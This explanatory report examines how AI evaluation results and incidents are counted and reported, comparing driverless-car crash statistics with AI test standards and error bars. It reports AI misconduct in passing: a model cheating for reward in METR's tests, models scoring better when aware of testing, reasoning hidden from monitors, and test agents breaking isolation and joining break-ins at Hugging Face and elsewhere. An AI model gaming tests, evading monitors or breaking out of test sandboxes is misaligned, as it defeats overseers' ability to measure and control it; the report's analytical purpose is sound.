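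Kaplan also argues that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. If the training tasks have flaws, a model can learn to cheat to get the reward, much as GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in METR's tests. In Anthropic's recent system cards, automated misalignment scores fell as the pretrained models got larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. That would be a reason to prefer larger pretrained models to smaller ones with more reinforcement learning. But Kaplan warns that the models also became more aware that they were being tested, which may have improved their scores.

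Some of his remarks support OpenAI's concern. He accepts that a stronger pretrained model can do more reasoning internally, where a monitor can't read it. Claude Mythos 5.1 was also better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. A limit that ignored pretraining could therefore miss a change that makes models harder to monitor.

Kaplan would combine capability tests run after all training is complete, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors working inside the companies. He also suggests that developers wait before using a new frontier model internally to build its successor. He says he is eager to work on shared measures, so perplexity could still be one part of an agreement.

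The rule for combining measures would matter as much as the measures themselves. Suppose developers set limits at a log-perplexity of 0.89 and a capability score of 145. If crossing either limit required a pause, GPT-4.5 would have triggered one through its log-perplexity and o3 through its capability score. If a pause required crossing both, none of the four models in the table would have triggered one.

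## How incidents are counted: driverless car crashes and AI agent break-ins

Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's driverless taxis had 372 reported crashes in about 50 million miles on public roads. That is 83% more crashes per mile than police recorded for human drivers in the same areas. But most of the 372 were minor crashes that a human driver would probably not have reported. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), left those out and found that Waymo crashed 68% less often than human drivers.

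Driverless cars are the best-documented case of counting AI incidents. Their safety can be measured in crashes per mile driven and compared with a long record of human driving. Break-ins to computer systems by AI agents have no natural equivalent to miles driven and no long human record for comparison.

### Which crashes count

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes of self-driving cars since 2021. Until June 2025, they had to report crashes that caused any amount of damage. Human drivers in California and Texas have to tell the police only about crashes that injure someone or cause at least $1,000 of damage, and many don't report even those.

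Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 records from all companies. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents on private land, those with a human driving and those that were not really crashes, which left 736. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors and the company name on its side. They answered yes for 80 crashes and maybe for 79. For Waymo's cars with no human driver, they answered yes for 25 and maybe for 39.

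The table recomputes their comparison under other rules, in crashes per million miles.

| Waymo crashes counted | Waymo | Human crashes counted | Humans | Waymo compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" only | 0.50 | police-reported | 4.06 | 88% lower |
| "Yes" and "maybe" (the study's rule) | 1.28 | police-reported | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| All 372 | 7.4 | police-reported | 4.06 | 83% higher |
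| All 372 | 7.4 | police-reported plus estimated unreported | about 8.3 | about 10% lower |

Waymo's crash rate is higher than the human rate in the third row, but that row counts every Waymo scrape and only the more serious human crashes. The last row corrects for this with NHTSA's estimate that the police never hear of 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes. Dividing the human counts by 0.4 and 0.68 roughly doubles the human rate, which puts Waymo 10% below humans. Waymo's website gives the unreported share of property-damage crashes as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another, and the higher figure would put Waymo 27% below. Even the corrected human rate may leave out the lightest contacts, which a Waymo car's sensors record and a person might not notice.

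The study's rule depends on the researchers' judgement, but any bias seems to be against Waymo. Across all companies, the records mention police involvement for only 68% of the crashes the researchers judged reportable and 42% of the "maybe" group.

### Injuries, airbags and the human baseline

Counting only the more serious crashes avoids most of this problem, because people are more likely to report them. Waymo publishes such figures for 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026.

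| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Airbag opens in the car being counted | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The two airbag rows show that Waymo could have advertised a larger reduction by counting only its own cars' airbags. Instead, its headline figure also covers people in the other vehicle. The serious-injury result is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers. It leaves out any case for which Waymo had not yet obtained the police report.

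The injury reductions have been stable as the mileage has grown. In a peer-reviewed study of its first 56.7 million driverless miles, Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. The latest figures are 93% and 96%.

Waymo adjusts the human rates in two ways. It raises the injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, which tend to be busy and have more crashes. This second adjustment raised the human rates by 18% to 29% when Waymo introduced it in 2024, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025). The table shows the effect of removing the adjustments one at a time and then substituting the IIHS study's rate.

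| Human injury-crash rate | Per million miles | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's published rate | 3.77 | 82% |
| Without the correction for unreported crashes | 2.56 | 74% |
| Without either adjustment | about 2.0 | about 66% |
| IIHS study's rate | 1.49 | 55% |

The third row assumes that the location adjustment is still 29%, as in 2024, and the IIHS rate covers earlier years and fewer cities. Waymo has fewer injury crashes than humans under every rule, though the size of its advantage varies a lot.

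The disagreement is greatest in San Francisco, where the human rate is 6.71 by Waymo's estimate and 1.27 in the IIHS study. The correction for unreported crashes would raise the IIHS figure only to about 1.9. Much of the remaining gap probably exists because the IIHS study included Oakland and other surrounding areas where Waymo's taxis did not drive. Waymo's estimate covers a narrower area that better matches where its taxis operate.

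Both sources leave freeways out of the human figures because Waymo had driven few miles on them. Both also include drunk and distracted drivers in those figures. Comparing Waymo with only sober, attentive drivers would be a harder test, but nobody has good figures for how many miles such people drive.

Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS comparison, 31 involved an empty car, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that its airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is about as large.

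Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes, or 0.2 per million miles. Comparing that rate with the rate for all human crashes would be unfair, because human drivers are not at fault in all of theirs either. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average. If one driver is mainly responsible for each crash, human drivers are mainly responsible for about 2.3 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate is 91% lower.

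### NHTSA's new reporting threshold

Since 16 June 2025, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) has required companies to report a minor crash only if it causes more than $1,000 of damage, involves no other vehicle, or happens because the self-driving car hit something. Companies must still report crashes with more serious consequences, such as an opened airbag. The law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* gives an example of a crash that companies no longer have to report, in which another driver hits a self-driving car and does less than $1,000 of damage.

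The IIHS data give an idea of how much the new rule could lower the counts. In 528 of the 736 crashes, or 72%, the self-driving car did not strike anything and the crash seemed too minor for the police. Not all of these would disappear, since some involved pedestrians or cyclists and a broken sensor can easily cost more than $1,000. But if all of them did, the self-driving car would be the striking vehicle in 33% of reported crashes instead of 9%, with no change in how the cars drove.

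NHTSA also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash unless they have different information. Duplicates and updates made up 42% of the records in the IIHS study, so the number of records could fall sharply without any drop in crashes.

Waymo stopped comparing itself with human drivers on the rate of crashes that cause any damage, because the new threshold depends on who hit whom and no human data set has such a rule. The change doesn't affect Waymo's figures for crashes with injuries or airbag deployments, since companies must still report all of them.

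### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla launched its robotaxis in Austin in June 2025 with human safety monitors on board. By mid-January 2026 the cars had crashed 14 times in an estimated 800,000 miles. Fortune (2026) calculated that this was four times the human crash rate based on Tesla's figure for minor collisions, or eight times the rate based on a figure attributed to NHTSA.

| Human baseline | Crashes per million miles | Tesla's rate of 17.5 as a multiple |
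|---|---|---|
| One minor collision per 229,000 miles (Tesla) | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| One crash per 500,000 miles (attributed to NHTSA) | 2.0 | 8.8 |
| Police-reported crashes in Austin (IIHS study) | 3.5 | 5.0 |

The second baseline, one crash per 500,000 miles, probably counts crashes when it should count crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A company's fleet total counts its cars, so the human figure must count cars too. Waymo gives the national rates as 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. The 500,000-mile figure is close to the crash rate. Using the crashed-vehicle rate instead would make Tesla's rate about five times the human one.

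Even five times may be too high, because some of the 14 crashes were minor. The IIHS study found that 22% of crashes across all companies were serious enough for the police. If the same share applied to Tesla, it would have had about three such crashes and a rate close to the human one. Tesla's true share is likely to be higher, because NHTSA's new threshold had already removed some minor crashes. The monitors may also have prevented crashes that the software would have had alone. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* reports that two of the 14 caused minor injuries, which is too few for a reliable injury rate.

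Tesla began removing the monitors in January 2026. In July its head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, told investors there had been "zero notable incidents" in 380,000 unsupervised miles, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. He said the reported incidents involved others hitting Tesla's cars while stationary. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a critical newsletter, counts three driverless crashes a month in NHTSA's data from May to July. Both statements can be true, depending on what "notable" means. Over 380,000 miles, human drivers in Austin would have had only 1.3 police-reported crashes, and a 27% chance of having none.

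Motorhead counted 24 crashes by driverless Teslas through the end of September, in nearly 2 million miles, or about 12 per million. Waymo's rate from 2021 to 2024 was 7.4 per million miles, under an old rule that required more crashes to be reported. Tesla's cars therefore appear to crash more often than Waymo's did. Severity is harder to compare. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* gives a median speed before the crash of 1 mph, but that figure covers all 43 robotaxi reports, including those for cars with monitors.

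In October Tesla reported no injuries in 3.11 million driverless miles, excluding miles with monitors, but Motorhead lists a driverless crash in August or September that sent someone to hospital. Neither account explains the conflict. At Austin's human rate of 1.42 injury crashes per million miles, Tesla would be expected to have had about 4.4 over that distance. The chance of having none by luck is about 1%, which would be good evidence that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do. If the Motorhead crash is counted, the chance of having so few rises to about 7%, above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance.

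It is also not always clear who was driving. Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote human operator was steering, but Tesla reported that its automated system was engaged in all five. Counting these crashes makes sense when judging the service's safety, but they would be counted separately in a test of the software alone.

### Tesla's supervised driving

Most of Tesla's automated miles come from private cars using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), in which a human must watch the road and take over when necessary. The crash rate therefore measures the software and the driver together and cannot show how safe the software would be without a driver.

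Tesla has claimed seven times fewer major collisions with Full Self-Driving. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, argues that the claim does not stand up to scrutiny. In May 2026, a Reuters investigation found that Tesla's statistics exaggerated the benefit about threefold, according to Electrek's *Tesla’s own AI trainers don’t trust ‘Full Self-Driving’ or its safety stats* (2026). Correcting for that would reduce the claimed sevenfold advantage to a little over twofold.

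One likely problem is that Tesla counts a major collision for its own cars when an airbag or similar restraint deploys, but its national average counts crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed away. A car can need towing without its airbags deploying, so the national figure probably includes milder crashes, which makes human drivers look worse.

Tesla also counts a crash only if the system was active within five seconds of it, according to *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*. NHTSA uses a 30-second window for automated driving systems. The longer window catches more crashes where the software caused trouble and then handed over control, but also more crashes it had nothing to do with.

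The mix of roads can also make a system look safer than it is. Suppose humans crash once per million miles on highways and three times per million miles on other roads, and drive 30% of their miles on highways. Their overall rate is 2.4 crashes per million miles. A system that is exactly as safe on each kind of road but drives 60% of its miles on highways has a rate of 1.8, so it looks 25% safer. Tesla publishes separate figures for the two kinds of road, which helps, but the national data aren't split the same way, so Tesla estimates the split from the pattern of crashes in its own manually driven cars.

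The better comparison is with similar cars. Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with the system on than in manually driven Teslas that have active safety features, such as automatic braking. That is a 1.7- to 3.2-fold advantage, compared with 3.4- to 10-fold against manually driven Teslas without those features. The first range is more relevant to someone deciding whether to switch the system on in a new car, although drivers may choose to use it on easier trips.

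### Break-ins by AI agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated with one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

This could count as one incident, because there was one test and one victim. It could also count as 700, one for each agent that attacked, or as 1,200 if breaking isolation is enough to qualify. The choice is similar to counting either crashes or crashed vehicles, but for cars it changes the rate by less than a factor of two.

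Counting 700 incidents would also overstate the evidence, because the agents influenced one another and their decisions were not independent. If one message persuaded hundreds of agents to join, the episode provides much more evidence about how groups of agents behave than about how often a single agent would attack on its own.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents that summer in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. That total excludes a separate incident reported by UK government testers, which brings the known break-ins by Claude models to at least five. Anthropic's record looks worse than OpenAI's by number of incidents, since OpenAI had a single break-in, at Hugging Face, but that break-in probably involved more agents than Anthropic's incidents did. Neither count shows which company's models are more likely to break in.

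Calculating an incident rate would require the number of test runs. Four incidents in 1,000 runs would be a rate of 0.4%, while four in a million would be 0.0004%. METR's figures have the same limitation. About 58% of the agents that communicated joined the attack, but this is not the share of all agents in the test.

The rate should also count only runs in which a break-in was possible. Suppose a developer makes 10,000 test runs, a faulty setting connects 50 of them to the internet, and the model breaks into an outside system in four of those 50. The rate is 0.04% of all runs but 8% of the runs with an opportunity. The first figure measures the safety of the whole testing operation, while the second better indicates what the model might do in a product with internet access. Adding thousands of properly isolated runs would not change the second figure.

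A developer that searches its old records carefully will tend to find more incidents than one that waits for a victim to complain, so a higher count may partly reflect better monitoring. Even for cars, the data needed to calculate an incident rate can be missing. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that NHTSA requires companies to report crashes but not miles. The IIHS researchers could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because it publishes its mileage voluntarily.

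### Users in distress and their messages

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how often ChatGPT conversations showed signs of serious mental distress, and published the results as both a share of users and a share of messages. The numbers of people in the table are the shares of users multiplied by ChatGPT's weekly users at the time, about 800 million.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
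|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The first row can be reported as "one message in 10,000", which sounds rare, or as "more than half a million people a week", which sounds like a public health emergency. The share of users is higher than the share of messages because one such conversation counts a person for the week, however many ordinary messages that person also sends. The share of users better measures how many people may need help, while the share of messages is more useful for planning how many conversations a safety system has to handle.

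The two shares in the suicide row also use different definitions. The share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts more generally. Readers therefore can't divide one by the other to find how many such messages each person sends.

A weekly figure does not show how many people are affected over a year. If 1.2 million people showed signs of suicidal intent each week, the annual total could range from 1.2 million, if they were the same people every week, to more than 60 million, if they were different people each week.

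OpenAI cautioned that because such conversations are rare, small differences in measurement can change the results a lot. If its method wrongly flagged 0.1% of users, the false alarms alone would equal two-thirds of the figure for suicidal intent. The estimates also count people in distress whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. Judging its effect would require a separate count of harmful replies and a baseline, such as how often similar people who do not use ChatGPT have the same symptoms.

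### Legal definitions of an incident

California's SB 53, the European Union's AI Act and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each define an incident by its consequences, but they differ on how serious those consequences must be.

| Source | What counts | Time to report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, "critical safety incident" | death or injury from stolen or altered model weights, or from loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
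| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | generally 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| OECD, "AI incident" | any harm to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of rights; harm to property, communities or the environment | none, since the definition is not a law |

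The Hugging Face break-in could be counted differently under each definition. If nobody was hurt, it would probably qualify under SB 53 only through the clause on deception. That clause excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it, so lawyers could argue over whether a hacking test is also a test of deceiving the developer. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models is clearer. Developers who sign it have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including a cyberattack. The OECD would call the break-in an incident if it caused harm, and uses "AI hazard" for events that could plausibly have led to harm.

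If a chatbot contributed to a user's suicide, the case would fall under the EU's and the OECD's definitions, because both include harm that an AI system causes indirectly. It would probably not qualify under California's SB 53, which defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Even 51 suicides linked to the same chatbot might not qualify, because each could count as a separate incident.

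None of the three definitions settles how many incidents to count when many agents act together. The OECD's definition allows a "series of events" to count as one incident, which suits the Hugging Face case, but it includes no rule for where a series ends. NHTSA's rules avoid some of these arguments by relying on events that are easy to recognise, such as an airbag opening or a car being towed. For AI agents, the closest equivalent would be any unauthorised access to a computer outside the test, whether or not it caused harm.

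## Standards proposed for reporting evaluation results

Developers who publish AI test results mostly set their own reporting rules, whereas companies that run driverless cars must follow NHTSA's rule on which crashes to report. Since 2025, researchers, evaluators and governments have proposed several standards for reporting AI test results, but only the European Union's has a regulator to enforce it.

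### What to disclose about a test

The most detailed checklist, STREAM, covers the reports that developers publish with their models. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies before setting out version 1 in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. They limited it to benchmarks of dangerous chemical and biological skills but expect it to be fairly easy to extend to fields such as cybersecurity.

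A developer who follows STREAM names the threat a test relates to, shows a sample question and response, and states how many questions the test has and how it was graded. The report also states the exact version of the model, which safeguards were active, and how testers tried to bring out the model's full ability. It gives scores with a measure of uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other test conditions. The developer also includes a human score for comparison or explains why there is none.

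STREAM also covers how developers draw conclusions from scores. Developers should state which results would show that a model has a dangerous ability, which would rule it out, and whether they set these conditions before testing. They should also report how long they had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements about them.

One of OpenAI's tests of o3 shows why such details matter. OpenAI used ProtocolQA, a published benchmark on laboratory procedures, but replaced its multiple-choice format with open questions to make it harder and more realistic. The change may well have improved the test, but anyone who compared the score with published ones without knowing about it would have drawn the wrong conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues point out that STREAM covers only the reporting, so a developer can satisfy every item while describing a poor test.

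The American guidance is broader and less settled. CAISI released AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks, as a draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still linked to that draft. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. Its reporting part deals with statistical uncertainty, sharing test details, and keeping claims within what the results support. In its comment on the draft, Princeton University urged NIST to make reliability a separate goal, arguing that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient. Pass^k is one measure of reliability.

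In its guidance, the International Network says that testers should always score every model by the same criteria. Whether they should also use the same prompts and settings for every model depends on their purpose. Testers who want to know the most a model can do should adapt the prompt to it, then document each change and its effect on the score. The guidance does not cover agent tests or tests of safeguards, so it does not apply to the September coding scores or the prompt injection results.

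The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who study AI evaluation, has a project called Every Eval Ever that provides a common file format for storing results. The format has fields for the model, its settings, the metric, who ran the test, and whether they were the model's developer or an outsider. A companion file can hold the result for each question. These records let readers trace an imprecise claim to its source. For instance, a score of 99.4% for GPT-5 on "MATH" may turn out to be its accuracy on one part of a 500-question version that Artificial Analysis ran.

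The EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a safety chapter for developers of the most capable models. Developers who sign it agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model when they release it. The report describes how they ran and scored each evaluation, how they drew out the model's abilities, and how the scores compare with human results and across versions and settings. It also includes at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which makes it harder to show only flattering examples.

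The public may see little of this, because signatories publish only a summary of the model report, and only where reducing the risks requires it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers following the Code's transparency chapter keep technical documentation for at least 10 years and give it to the AI Office on request, but the Code only recommends publishing it.

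### Who ran the test and on what terms

AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. It covers outside evaluators' independence, their access and their openness about both. METR staff helped write it, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, lists METR, Transluce and SecureBio as early adopters.

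Under AEF-1, evaluators complete a checklist. They state, for example, whether the company under test had organisational or financial control over them, and whether any of their staff also work for that company or its direct competitors.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that these questions leave large gaps. The employment question covers only people who hold both jobs at once, so it misses someone who left the company last month or is about to join it. The journal PNAS, by comparison, asks for competing interests from the previous 48 months. One evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic during METR's assessment of the company, yet the correct answer on the checklist was still "No". Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own disclosures, so readers could learn of the talks, but not from the answer to AEF-1's question.

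Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 rules out control by the company under test but not by its rivals. OpenAI named the research company Goodfire as one of its assessors in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would allow Goodfire to continue as an assessor. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that nothing in the public announcements suggests Anthropic controls Goodfire. The period covered by the employment question could easily be lengthened. Rivals' investments are harder to deal with, because few organisations have the skills to test these models and many of them have taken money from the industry.

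### MLPerf's closed and open divisions

These proposals all let testers choose their own conventions as long as they disclose them. MLPerf, a family of speed tests for AI hardware and software that began in 2018, fixes the conventions instead. In the closed division of its training test, every entrant trains the same model to the same level of quality, and the fastest wins. In the open division, entrants may change the model and the training method but must reach the same level. MLCommons, the industry group that runs MLPerf, publishes the two sets of results separately.

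MLPerf's rules also settle several questions that the AI companies argued about. Training times vary by chance, so entrants make a fixed number of runs, drop the fastest and the slowest, and average the rest. Each result carries a label showing whether the system is available to customers now, expected to be available soon, or a research system they cannot get. Entrants check one another's submissions before publication.

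A coding benchmark could copy MLPerf's closed and open divisions. The closed division would run every model in mini-SWE-agent with the same limits and number of attempts, and the open division would accept each developer's own product. The September launch tables put both kinds of result in the same column. MLPerf's availability labels would also suit models that customers could not get, such as the experimental Llama 4 and the December version of o3.

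NIST's new AITE programme, still in its first phase, is similar to a closed division. It tests volunteers' models on unseen data, with common metrics and scoring (NIST, 2026).

### Error bars

If a model solves a share p of n tasks, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1−p)/n)

A score of 80% on 500 tasks has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 76.5% to 83.5%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

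Small tests have much larger standard errors. On the 30-question AIME, the formula gives a standard error of about 6 points for o3-mini-high's score of 86.7% and almost 8 points for Grok 3's single-attempt score of 77.3%. Averaging repeated attempts reduces these errors somewhat, but the 9-point gap is still weak evidence about which model was better at contest mathematics in general.

The formula applies when the benchmark is a sample of a wider class of tasks. In AI 800-3, a final report from February 2026, NIST showed that the formula's intervals are too wide for a model's accuracy on the benchmark's own questions. The only uncertainty in that accuracy is whether the model would get the same results if it answered the same questions again.

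Suppose a model always solves 350 of the 500 tasks, never solves 50, and solves each of the other 100 half the time. Its true score is 80%. The table gives the standard error, in percentage points, for both purposes.

| Attempts per task | These 500 tasks | All tasks of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.79 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 1.55 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 1.50 |

Increasing the number of attempts per task from 5 to 25 more than halves the error from variation between attempts, but barely changes the error from testing a limited sample of tasks. Anthropic made this increase on SWE-bench Verified between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The extra attempts give a steadier score on the benchmark's 500 bugs, but someone who wants to know how well a model fixes bugs in general would learn more from new tasks.

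NIST also tried generalised linear mixed models, which estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. On results from 22 models, this method gave narrower intervals than the simple methods, but it requires more assumptions, which NIST wants testers to disclose. It can also show differences that averages don't. For example, the models scored about 83% on both simple table-reading questions and logical fallacy questions, but their results on individual table questions were more consistent across attempts.

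The basic formula also assumes that the tasks are independent, which fails when they come in groups, such as several questions about one document. If every group has m tasks and the results within a group have correlation r, the corrected standard error is the original one multiplied by

√(1 + (m − 1)r)

With 50 groups of 10 tasks and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.92, which raises the 1.8 points to 3.4. At a correlation of 1, the 500 tasks would provide no more information than 50 independent ones. This is a concern for SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from only 12 software projects, with nearly half from one of them.

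### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Suppose Model A solves 400 of 500 tasks (80%) and Model B solves 385 (77%). Treating the scores as unrelated gives the 3-point difference a standard error of √(1.79² + 1.88²) = 2.6 points, so the lead could easily be luck. But both models tried the same tasks, and the tasks that both solved or both failed do not help to separate them. A paired comparison uses only the others. If A alone solved b tasks and B alone solved c, the standard error of the difference is

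√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

| Tasks only A solved | Tasks only B solved | Difference | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 | 3 points | 1.3 points | 0.4 to 5.6 |
| 60 | 45 | 3 points | 2.0 points | −1.0 to 7.0 |

The scores are 80% and 77% in both rows. In the first row, the models mostly solve the same tasks, and A's lead is statistically significant. In the second, their results differ on more than twice as many tasks, and the lead is not significant. Readers cannot distinguish these cases using only the two percentages or separate confidence intervals. They need to know which tasks each model solved, which is a good reason to publish results question by question in a shared format.

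### How much developers disclose now

Few benchmark papers include even the simpler statistics. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' spring 2025 reports, on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the STREAM standard. Each report included useful details that the others left out. All three were weak on giving examples of test material and on fully describing how testers drew out the model's abilities. The reports predate STREAM, so the comparison shows the developers' reporting habits rather than their compliance with the standard. These reports were among the most detailed available, so others probably do worse.

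In the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published by the campaign group Future of Life Institute, reviewers grade AI companies on safety. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, partly for its relatively strong transparency. OpenAI led on risk assessment because it ran a broader set of evaluations and worked with various outside testers. The three companies that failed were xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The grades cover both what companies disclose and what they do, so they do not show how much of a checklist like STREAM a company would satisfy.

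### Testing the proposals against the disputes

The table treats each proposal as if it had applied to every test in the earlier disputes, including tests that STREAM does not yet cover. "Exposes" means that readers would have seen more easily how the rules differed, but there would still have been no agreement on which rule to use. The second column combines STREAM, AI 800-2 and the EU's model report, which require similar details, and treats the resulting reports as public.

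| Dispute | Detailed test report | Shared result format | AEF-1 | Closed division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3's 64-answer vote | no effect | exposes | no effect | prevents |
| Versions of Llama 4 and o3 | exposes | exposes | no effect | exposes |
| Coding scores of September 2026 | exposes | exposes | no effect | prevents |
| Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol | no effect | no effect | no effect | no effect |
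| AA-Omniscience hallucination rates | no effect | exposes | no effect | no effect |
| DeepSeek V4's lag | no effect | no effect | no effect | prevents |
| Prompt injection rates | exposes | exposes | no effect | prevents |
| Anthropic's research speed-up | prevents in part | no effect | exposes | no effect |
| Crash and break-in counts | no effect | no effect | no effect | no effect |

Detailed reporting helps least when testers have already disclosed their scoring rules. xAI labelled the Grok 3 scores that came from a vote across several answers, and Artificial Analysis published its formula. CAISI listed the harness, token budgets and field weights it used for DeepSeek V4. The disagreements continued because people preferred different rules or misread the published ones. Results for each question would have helped more with Grok 3, because anyone with 64 of o3-mini's answers to each question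 could have calculated its missing vote-based score.

The closed division prevents four of the disputes by choosing one convention for everyone. This is realistic for a coding leaderboard, where one owner sets the rules, but much less so for DeepSeek V4, because DeepSeek and an American government body would first have to agree on which skills matter and how much. A fixed rule would not have helped METR with GPT-5.6 Sol either, because METR applied the rule it already had and did not trust the result.

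STREAM might have prevented part of the argument over Anthropic's threshold. If Anthropic had stated in advance which measurement would count as a doubling, what starting rate it would use, and what it would do if the evidence was unclear, Cotra would have had less to interpret. Readers would still have lacked the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report. AEF-1 can make the terms of such redactions public, but it cannot restore the redacted evidence.

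Error bars would have had a smaller effect across the whole list. They would have shown that the top three models on DeepSWE were tied, but not which harness OpenAI used.

### Objections and replies

The most practical objection to these standards is the resources they require. In a summary of a discussion among evaluators, AISI notes that evaluators have limited money, staff and time, and leaves open what they should do first. Much of STREAM takes little extra work, because testers already know which model they ran and how many questions it answered. Human baselines and extra runs are the expensive parts. A tester who can afford only one could often skip the extra runs, since going from 5 attempts to 25 costs five times as much and does little to improve estimates of accuracy beyond the benchmark's own questions.

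Reporting is harder to standardize when some details need to stay secret. A full account of a biological test could help someone misuse a model, and publishing test questions lets developers train on them. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave the hazardous details out of the report, give them to an independent body such as AISI, and include that body's statement in the report. This works if readers trust the body, but it works less well when a government institute runs the secret test itself, as CAISI did with PortBench, because someone else would then have to check the institute.

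A fixed protocol can also become outdated within months. Terminal-Bench's scores changed so much between versions 2.1 and 4.0 that they are not comparable. MLPerf handles this problem by periodically replacing its tests. Reporting rules should last longer than protocols, since a requirement to name the harness still makes sense after everyone switches to a new one.

NIST seems undecided about how much to standardise. Around the time it launched AITE, which uses common scoring, it released a draft of AI 200-2, which helps organisations build their own assessments instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). The two approaches are compatible if organisations use common tests to compare models and their own tests to decide what to buy.

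The most fundamental objection to disclosure requirements is that they don't settle which scoring rule to use. A developer can satisfy every item of STREAM and still lead its announcement with the most flattering of several correct figures. One reply is that full records let readers apply whichever rule suits them, as they could with CAISI's table for DeepSeek V4. But few readers will do the arithmetic, and a headline has room for only one number. For public comparisons, it therefore seems better to fix the scoring rule as well, as the International Network advises, and let developers show other results beside it.

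### Hardt's case for rankings

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist and author of *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026), thinks people expect the wrong thing from benchmarks. Quanta Magazine reports that he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" and considers them fundamentally broken but repairable. Their foundations are weak, yet the field made enormous progress by competing on them.

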